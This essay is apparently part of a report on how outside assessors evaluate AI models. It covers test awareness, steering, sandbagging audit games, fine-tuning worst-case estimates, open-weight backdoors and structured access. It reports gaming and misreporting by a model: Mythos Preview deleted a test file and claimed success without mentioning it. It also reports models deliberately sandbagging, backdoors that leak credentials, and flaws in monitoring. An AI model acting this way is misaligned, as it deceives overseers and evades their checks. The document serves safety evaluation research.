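The tools also disagreed about a case from training. Mythos Preview was told to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a test that had been passing, so it deleted the file containing that test and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The activation descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, for example by mentioning a worry about being penalised. A sparse autoencoder found features for knowingly breaking a rule, but none specific to graders.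 Anthropic is inclined to trust the descriptions and suspects that its sparse autoencoders missed a feature for graders.

That may be right, but the model had read in its prompt that most of its reward came from making the failing tests pass, so the idea of grading in a description could have come from there. Anthropic didn't test whether the supposed thoughts about a grader affected what the model did. An assessor could have found the misconduct itself by comparing the model's report with the list of files. The internals pointed to a possible motive, which would help a developer decide what to change in training.

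### Suppressing the awareness

If a direction in the activations represents "this is a test", researchers can steer against it and watch how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included experiments of this kind, and the company used the same general method for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

For Mythos Preview, the researchers built three vectors from contrasting pairs of prompts. The pairs differed in whether an agent recognised a test, whether anyone was monitoring the output, and whether an agent behaved differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the typical size of the model's middle-layer activations. Much stronger steering began to produce garbled or odd replies.

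With this steering, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more often in the automated audits. Its cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it increased the most. It also became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. Average scores for deceiving users rose a little, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. These results come from an early version of Mythos Preview.

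As a control, the researchers steered with vectors built from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These vectors had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. The control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, but it doesn't show that the test-awareness vector removed only test awareness.

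The pattern of results gives some reason to doubt that the subtracted vector isolates test awareness. In many of Anthropic's tests, a user tries to manipulate the model, so a direction for "this is a test" could overlap with one for "this person has bad intentions". Subtracting it might make the model more trusting in general, which would explain why cooperation with misuse rose most and deception hardly changed. The fall in spoken awareness doesn't show that the model was less aware of being tested, since a vector that only stopped it from talking about tests would produce the same fall.

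Researchers could check this by applying the same steering to requests that the model already treats as real. If the steered model also helps more with harmful requests in that setting, the vector is weakening its caution and not just its test awareness. They could also steer with a vector for distrust of users that is unrelated to testing, and compare the effects.

Until someone has made such comparisons, the steered rate is a stress test, not an estimate of how the model behaves in real use. It could be too high if the vector also removes caution, or too low if the mild steering leaves much of the awareness in place. Steering still provides useful evidence about serious hidden behaviour. If Mythos Preview had been restraining itself only because it recognised the tests, steering might have exposed this, but it uncovered no egregious deception.

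### Abilities that a model conceals

Test awareness could distort measurements of ability as well as behaviour. Developers use tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that recognised such a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests could also miss a dangerous skill if a developer tried to remove it but accidentally hid it instead.

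The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested ways to detect concealed abilities in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. Two of them performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a kind of password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three were benign, but two of those had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, and another 80 when training was allowed.

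The table shows the probability the blue team gave that each model was sandbagging. To win, the team had to give at least 90% for each of the two sandbaggers and at most 50% for each of the other models.

| Model | What it was | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
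| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when tossing a coin would average two and a half. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. (The scoring rule probably encouraged the team to state its beliefs more strongly than it held them.)

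Most of the blue team's misjudgements came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar had learned to make the same sort of mistakes as a real, weaker model, so its errors looked natural. An automated reader accused Baobab of sandbagging partly because its score of 49.9% seemed too carefully chosen. The team found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size, but Yew was a copy of the weak model they were using as a trusted reference.

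The team also looked for prompts that raised scores unexpectedly, reasoning that a sandbagger would have more ability in reserve. But benign models improved too, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task, and each model responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than some of the benign models. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, black-box methods had caught one of two sandbaggers with no false positives. The failure of these methods here is therefore mainly evidence about cases where a developer sets out to fool the testers.

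Probes, which the blue team trained to separate honest from dishonest statements, did better. Cedar's probe scores were clearly elevated on many tasks. They fell when the researchers later supplied the password, which suggests that the probe was detecting something connected with the sandbagging. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. On tic-tac-toe, Cedar's probe scores were higher when it played correctly than when it blundered.

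The probe failed completely on Oak. The team discovered this when it told the model to sandbag and the probe's score didn't rise, so it rightly ignored that probe. The team also largely ignored the probe on Cedar because it couldn't convincingly show that the probe worked. White-box access gave the team a correct warning about the model it most needed to catch, but the team declared that model safe. The rules also favoured the probes, since the red team couldn't train its models to defeat methods that read activations.

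Further training revealed the most. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much their scores rose on the rest of that task. Cedar's scores rose sharply wherever it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew, and it never trained any model on the hacking challenges, where Oak was concealing its ability. When the researchers did this training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

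Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the moves it had just seen. Even for a real sandbagger, the gain can overstate how much ability was concealed. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of its 35-point rise wasn't evidence of concealment.

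These false positives matter much more if the assessor wants to know whether a model is deceiving her than if she wants to know what it could do if misused. A skill that appears after one worked example is easy to elicit, whether the model was hiding it or only needed a hint. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends such training for removing possible sandbagging, even though it is less reliable for detecting sandbagging. The researchers warn, however, that models with a password may reveal their abilities more easily than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

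### Fine-tuning as an estimate of the worst case

An assessor who uses prompts to search for harmful answers learns only the worst she has found so far. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether altering the model gives a more cautious estimate of the worst it can do. They used 65 versions of the open model Llama 3 8B, in which eight methods had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology, and compared how much of that knowledge various attacks could recover.

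In one version, suppression lowered the score on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to 28%, so an assessor might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But an attack that altered the model itself brought the score back to 66%.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also used an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the institute's researchers knew about beforehand. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The result after fine-tuning is therefore a good cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar prompt might extract, but an assessor can't treat it as an upper limit, because the institute's attack did better on five models.

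The 65 models also provide less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would, because nearly all come from successive stages of the same eight suppression methods, applied to the same original model. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked nine other versions of Llama 3 8B to make them comply with harmful requests. Eight of these had been trained to refuse such requests, and the ninth to comply. Larger models might respond differently.

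Fine-tuning can also teach a model something it didn't know, as Oak's excessive gain suggests. To check whether fine-tuning taught the knowledge or recovered it, a researcher could give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model improved just as much, the test would reveal little about what the first model was concealing.

This distinction matters less in practice for a model whose weights anyone can download, because other people can fine-tune it too. Users of a closed model can only send prompts, but the estimate still helps the developer allow for prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

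### What access each result required

| Result | Access required |
|---|---|
| o3 mentioned tests more often after training | The full reasoning text |
| Removing o3's remarks about tests increased covert actions | The ability to edit that text and continue from it |
| Mythos Preview showed mostly unspoken awareness | Activations, and a model trained to describe them |
| Steering against awareness increased cooperation with misuse | The ability to change activations during a run |
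| A probe flagged Cedar | Activations |
| One worked example revealed Cedar's abilities | Fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of the worst case | Fine-tuning |

Outside assessors could have obtained all of these results without a copy of the weights if the developer had run the necessary operations for them. For fine-tuning, a service that accepts their examples and lets them query the resulting model would be enough. The best evidence on concealed abilities therefore supports letting assessors modify a model more than it supports letting them look inside it.

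The case for reading activations is stronger when a model's awareness of being tested is unspoken, because its text doesn't mention it. An assessor with only black-box access can still look for the effects of this awareness by comparing the model's behaviour in two versions of the same scenario, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as she can make it. A large difference would suggest that recognising tests changes the model's behaviour, provided both versions have the same stakes. If she finds no difference, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Activations could help her distinguish these cases if she had a reliable way to read them.

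## Publishing the weights so that anyone can inspect them

Much of the evidence on what access to internals can do comes from models whose developers have published the weights. Researchers planted flaws in 56 copies of one such model, Llama 3.3 70B, without needing Meta's permission, and anyone who doubts their results can download the same model and repeat the experiment. Supporters of open weights think such inspection makes AI safer.

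Supporters of open weights made their case most prominently on 24 July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from a group of companies, says that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Many of them sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, and most of the letter is about competition and cost, but its safety argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

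### The case for open weights

The signatories say that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Publishing the weights lets many people look for such failures. If each of $n$ groups has a probability $p$ of finding a flaw, and they search independently, the probability that at least one finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If fifty groups inspect the weights and each has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them finds it. The chance is lower if they all use the same tools and miss the same things.

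Outsiders who have the weights also don't depend on the developer's goodwill. A company that grants access can refuse its critics, limit which experiments researchers run, or end the arrangement when the findings embarrass it.

Open weights also give inspectors a fixed object to study, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes Anthropic retiring two Claude models from its interface, which forced every application built on them to switch models or stop working. Someone who found a flaw in a retired model can no longer demonstrate it. Two laboratories that download a model's weights can confirm that they tested the same model by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files.

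Hosted access has limited government testing. The British and American AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 days before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's hosting setup restricted them to a selection of their hacking tests. They had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. With the weights, they could have run every test on their own computers and kept their private test questions from the developer.

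### Where the comparison with software fails

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which they say showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Suppose a programmer has hidden a line of code that sends out the user's passwords whenever a certain word appears. A reviewer can read the line, understand what it does and delete it. Other reviewers can then check the small change, and users can install the new version.

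*With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When a coding tool ran the model and the trigger appeared, the model leaked a project's credentials. The researchers warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor.

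A reviewer who opens that model's file finds about seven billion numbers that she can't interpret, and none stands out as suspicious. If she has the original file, she can see that someone changed it, but she can't tell from the changed numbers what the change does. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. In a model with 70 billion weights, 0.02% would be 14 million numbers to explain.

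For this reason, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a cryptographic signature on the file. They write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A signature protects users from someone who tampers with the model after publication, but not from a developer who put the backdoor there.

Flaws in published weights can also be harder to fix than flaws in a program. A program's maintainers can't force anyone to install a corrected version, but most users want it because the flaw endangers them. If a model's flaw is that it helps people commit crimes, the people who most need to update want to keep the flaw, and they can use the old copy indefinitely.

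Weights resemble source code in that people can modify them. Anyone with modest equipment can fine-tune an open model without knowing how it works. Open weights therefore help people change a model more than they help them understand it.

### What the weights leave out

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", so releasing the weights alone isn't enough.

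A system may qualify even if nobody outside the developer can read its training data. The definition lets developers withhold data they can't legally share, provided they describe its origin and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. An article from All Things Open explains why the drafters didn't treat data as the source code of AI. Source code gives a computer explicit instructions, whereas training data shapes a model through patterns. Even with all the data, a reader couldn't work out a model's behaviour the way a programmer can work out a program's from its source code.

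Inspecting a model's training data can reveal things that its weights can't, including where its knowledge came from and whether it learned from copyrighted or biased text. OpenAI described the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, but did not publish it. An auditor who found a fault in gpt-oss therefore could not look up the examples that caused it.

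Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) point out that AI systems are too complex to divide simply into open and closed. In *Nature* in 2024, Widder, Whittaker and West criticised people who apply ideas about openness from software to AI. They accepted that the most open systems allow some oversight and experimentation, but argued that openness alone doesn't reduce a few companies' control of the industry.

### What outsiders have found

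Outsiders have used the published weights of gpt-oss to recover a little of what OpenAI did not disclose about the model. The weights include a vector for each of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and these vectors differ greatly in length. (The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so (3, 4) has length 5.) Around 936 tokens have vectors only about 2 long, probably because they never appeared in training and a routine step kept shrinking their weights. The vectors for some common English words are more than 200 long, as are those for a number of odd Chinese phrases, many of them from gambling and pornographic websites.

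Analysts took 50 Chinese tokens with especially long vectors and asked gpt-oss and GPT-5, a closed model that uses nearly the same vocabulary, to translate each one four times. A model receives a token as a single unit rather than as characters, so a correct translation suggests that the token appeared in its training data. Both models translated some phrases reliably and failed on others. These results are good evidence that certain phrases were in the training data, but weak evidence about their source. Recognised phrases tended to appear more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, which may mean that the text came from there or only that those phrases are common online.

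The analysts saved queries by using the gpt-oss weights to choose which tokens to ask about, but they could have done this work without the weights. OpenAI has published the list of tokens, and asking about every token four times would take about 800,000 short queries. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison) describes how someone searched DeepSeek's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for glitches by asking the model to repeat them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) had already set out to automatically detect tokens that a model has barely seen in training.

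Governments have mostly tested open models by questioning them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Testers could get all of these results through an ordinary interface, though running the model themselves would rule out interference by the developer.

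| Finding | Would access through an interface have been enough? |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss and GPT-5 had met phrases from adult websites | Yes, with many more queries |
| DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered most malicious requests after a jailbreak | Yes |
| Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts | Yes, and the testers had no more than that |
| Llama 3 8B kept hazardous knowledge after developers had suppressed it | Only if the interface allowed fine-tuning |
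| Mislabelled training pairs made OLMo 2 comply with harmful requests | No, and the weights alone weren't enough either |

Companies also advertise tools that need the weights. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* presents a program that lets developers inspect and steer a model while it runs. In IBM's example, an imaginary bank has an assistant that 1% of the time confuses the bank's products with a rival's. IBM says the tool would find the connections responsible and could correct them, but reports no measured results.

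### What release costs

The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". After release, the developer can't withdraw the weights, and modified copies are difficult to trace. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do the same for a copy on a private machine.

Safeguards that developers train into a model may not last once its weights are published. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models CAISI had evaluated, but added that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well those resist prompts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models listed on Hugging Face under "abliterated",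 a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model may also accidentally damage its safeguards while leaving its other abilities intact, so its new owner may not notice.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

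The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. The hacking version hardly improved and still scored below o3. No model in the study broke into any of the simulated networks without hints.

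OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss also stayed below the threshold, even after the hostile training, and OpenAI then published the weights.

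Wallace and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their estimate. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. They also didn't give rival open models the same hostile training, so those models' true worst case is higher than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss probably adds less to existing risks than the comparison implies.

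They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If every new open model scores three points above the last, each step looks minor, but ten of them add up to thirty points. Ten months after gpt-oss, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. OpenAI's reassuring comparison with o3 covered one model in August 2025 and is not evidence about the risks of later ones.

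Few other developers have published anything comparable. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting such tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches for evaluating the particular risks of open-weight models. It reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that one had been evaluated with all four approaches and most with none.

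### Everyone, or chosen inspectors

The most informative safety test of gpt-oss was the hostile fine-tuning that OpenAI did itself, before anyone outside the company had the weights. An outside team could have done the same under an agreement. Since the test helps show whether publishing the weights is safe, it makes sense to run it before publishing them.

Public release attracts inspectors whom no developer would have thought to invite, which matters most for flaws that nobody expects. For flaws that take skill and money to find, a few good teams can make up for being few. If they search independently, five teams that each have a 30% chance of finding a flaw have an 83% chance of finding it between them, compared with 92% for fifty teams with a 5% chance each. Secure access for selected assessors can therefore provide much of the benefit of public inspection, as long as the developer can't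 choose only friendly ones.

Dario Amodei, who didn't sign the letter, set out his objections a few days later on Anthropic's website. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expects biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might quickly help someone create a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years. He would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest here as well.

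Open models sometimes help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. This is a good argument for letting people *use* open models, and the signatories make several others, but none of them shows that public inspection makes a model safer.

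The case for publishing a model's weights so that anyone can inspect them depends on how much harm its misuse could cause. If the model adds little to what people can already download, even after hostile fine-tuning, publishing it adds almost no risk, and the public inspection is well worth having. With a much more capable model, the possible harm is greater and permanent, and selected assessors can do most of the same checks. I don't think inspection alone is a good enough reason to publish the weights of such a model.

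The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. If companies published older models this way, the public could check how well the original safety claims had held up, but the inspection would come too late for people who had relied on a model when it was new.

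### From open models to stronger closed ones

Some findings from open models apply to closed ones. The phrases found through the weights of gpt-oss also exposed part of GPT-5's training data, because the two models share most of their vocabulary. Researchers have found similar persona features in open models and in GPT-4o, and prompts developed on open models have worked against closed ones.

These examples involve a shared component, a general pattern of learning or an attack that someone could try directly on the closed model. A clean inspection of one model doesn't carry over to another in the same way. Breiman's small networks reached different solutions even when trained on the same data, so an auditor who finds no backdoor in gpt-oss has learned almost nothing about whether GPT-5 has one.

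Open models also trail the best closed ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month gap for one leading Chinese model in April 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the gap is usually about six months. A method that works on an open model may therefore soon be used on a closed model with abilities that the method's developers never saw in testing. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in the 41 hacking tasks that UK AISI and CAISI gave it, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. Researchers can learn a good deal from Kimi K3's weights, but they can't use them to study how a model represents a skill that Kimi K3 doesn't have.

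## Giving outside assessors restricted access

Because the most capable models are closed, outsiders can study their internals only on terms the developer accepts. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let chosen assessors run tests there. Researchers call this structured access, and it is a middle option between publishing the weights and keeping everyone out.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have only black-box access, little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper therefore treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate things that a developer can restrict.

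Generous access to records is of limited use without enough time to read them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three people from outside the company went into OpenAI to investigate. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was a researcher from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they rated the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than human researchers'.

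### Three levels and the European rules

Charnock and colleagues combine different kinds of access into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities | "the state of the art" |
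| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | "more innovative" processes |

The three standards in the last column come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can meet any of the three standards, but the Code doesn't define what each one includes. Charnock and colleagues propose the mapping themselves and expect the standards to change. If their mapping is right, a developer could sometimes comply by offering only black-box access.

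The Code is more specific about access for a developer's own staff. Apollo Research notes that "adequate access" for in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a more direct power to evaluate general-purpose models. It can do so to check whether a model complies, if the developer's documents leave this unclear, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 doesn't mention activations or fine-tuning, so a developer and the Commission could disagree about how deep the access must be.

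### Testing weights without taking them away

Suppose an assessor wants to build a probe for deception in a closed model. She needs to use the model's activations, but she doesn't need a copy of the weights. With a restricted interface, the work could go like this:

1. She sends the developer's server a set of transcripts labelled honest or deceptive, and chooses a layer.
2. The server runs the model on the transcripts, records the activations and fits the probe.
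3. She sends new transcripts, and the server returns one score for each. She also asks for a second probe fitted to randomly shuffled labels, to see how well a meaningless probe would do.
4. She asks the server to steer the model along the probe's direction, and then along random directions of equal length, and she reads the replies.

She never receives a weight or an activation. Fine-tuning can work similarly, on a temporary copy of the model that the server deletes afterwards.

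The developer can also cap how much data leaves the server, which works much better if the server does the analysis and returns only scores. If each score takes four bytes, a million transcripts produce four megabytes, far too little to smuggle out a copy of a 140-gigabyte model. If an assessor could instead download every activation from a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, one 1,000-token conversation would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, and about a hundred conversations would match the weights in size.

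The weakness of a restricted interface is that the assessor has to trust what the server returns. A dishonest developer could run a better-behaved model than the one the assessor requested, or return altered scores. The assessor can look for inconsistencies but can't see which model file the server loaded.

An assessor who works on the developer's premises can see more. She can read code, ask an engineer what a log entry means and follow up on unexpected findings the same day. The developer can give her a company laptop and an account that expires automatically, escort her around the building and record every file she opens. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use on-site document rooms, escorts and personnel screening.

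Confidential computing aims to reduce how much the developer and the assessor have to trust each other. It relies on processors that can encrypt part of their memory, called a secure enclave, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The two sides agree on a test program, and the processor loads it into the enclave and signs a fingerprint of what it loaded. The developer checks the fingerprint before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, so it knows that no other program will get them. The assessor checks it before sending her private test questions, so she knows the developer can't read them. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the output they agreed on.

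If the program also computes a fingerprint of the weights file, the assessor can later check whether the developer released the same model. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker. Enclaves suit fixed tests better than exploration, because both sides have to approve a new program each time the assessor wants to test a new idea.

Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They think such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Zero-knowledge proofs, another such tool, would let a developer prove that a result came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights.

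### What can still leak

Even a model's output scores can reveal something about its design. Suppose the last step of a tiny model turns two numbers, $a$ and $b$, into scores for three possible tokens:

$$s_1 = a, \qquad s_2 = b, \qquad s_3 = a + b.$$

Whatever the prompt, the third score equals the sum of the first two, so someone who sees only the scores can work out that the model computes all three from two numbers. Suppose a larger model has 8,192 numbers per token and scores 100,000 tokens. An outsider can collect somewhat more than 8,192 complete lists of scores and find that every further list is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals the network's width, which developers may want to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2024), who recovered details of this kind from log-probabilities, which are the same scores with a constant subtracted from each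 list.

Deeper access creates more serious risks. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters learns how to get past those filters, and her notes would be useful to an attacker.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts the risks into seven categories and rates the severity of each for six types of access, from simple queries to the developer's computing infrastructure. Four categories concern the model itself. Someone could steal it, rebuild its abilities elsewhere, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. The other three are ordinary office security problems, such as a file left exposed, a stolen password or a login that still works after the project ends.

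Charnock and colleagues, whose project Google supported, drew their ratings from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. The ratings are therefore informed judgements about what could go wrong, not a count of leaks by evaluators. The researchers consider such leaks unlikely and think existing safeguards could probably manage the risks.

An enclave cannot stop evaluators from remembering what they learn. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. AI companies have the same worry about staff who work inside their offices, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

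An on-site inspection found the flaws mentioned in that headline. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI has since told them that it fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

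The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redacted information on their own.

Outside assessors also use restricted interfaces, though often without access to activations. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that provided the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

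### The demand for parity

In May 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed that outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluators used. The developer could refuse only by showing that outsiders don't need that access or that an alternative would work as well.

Apollo's main example is steering, which Anthropic used to suppress signs of test awareness inside its models and see whether they behaved worse. An outsider with ordinary access can't repeat that experiment. Apollo asks for a "steerable endpoint" rather than the weights or the steering vectors. This interface lets an evaluator question the model while the developer's server applies the vectors.

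Parity alone would require nothing from a developer that never examines its own model's internals. It might also discourage developers from examining them, since they would have to share each new kind of access they used. Apollo therefore also proposes a minimum level of access: the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations.

An example in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) supports the first item. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have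 had no reason to doubt the good result. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces since GPT-5.

The case for sharing activations is weaker, because evaluators still have to interpret them. Apollo wants developers to provide them by default whenever an evaluator can reasonably suspect sandbagging or test awareness, and argues that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signals in text. But in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, investigators largely ignored a probe's correct warning because they couldn't show that the probe worked. Outsiders with the same activations would face the same difficulty, though they could check whether a developer had reported its own readings fairly.

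Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers before release, so it would benefit from its own proposal. Developers have interests at stake too. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive", and gives information about compute and training as an example. OpenAI says its protocols for outside assessors "balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight", and the independence and integrity of the assessments.

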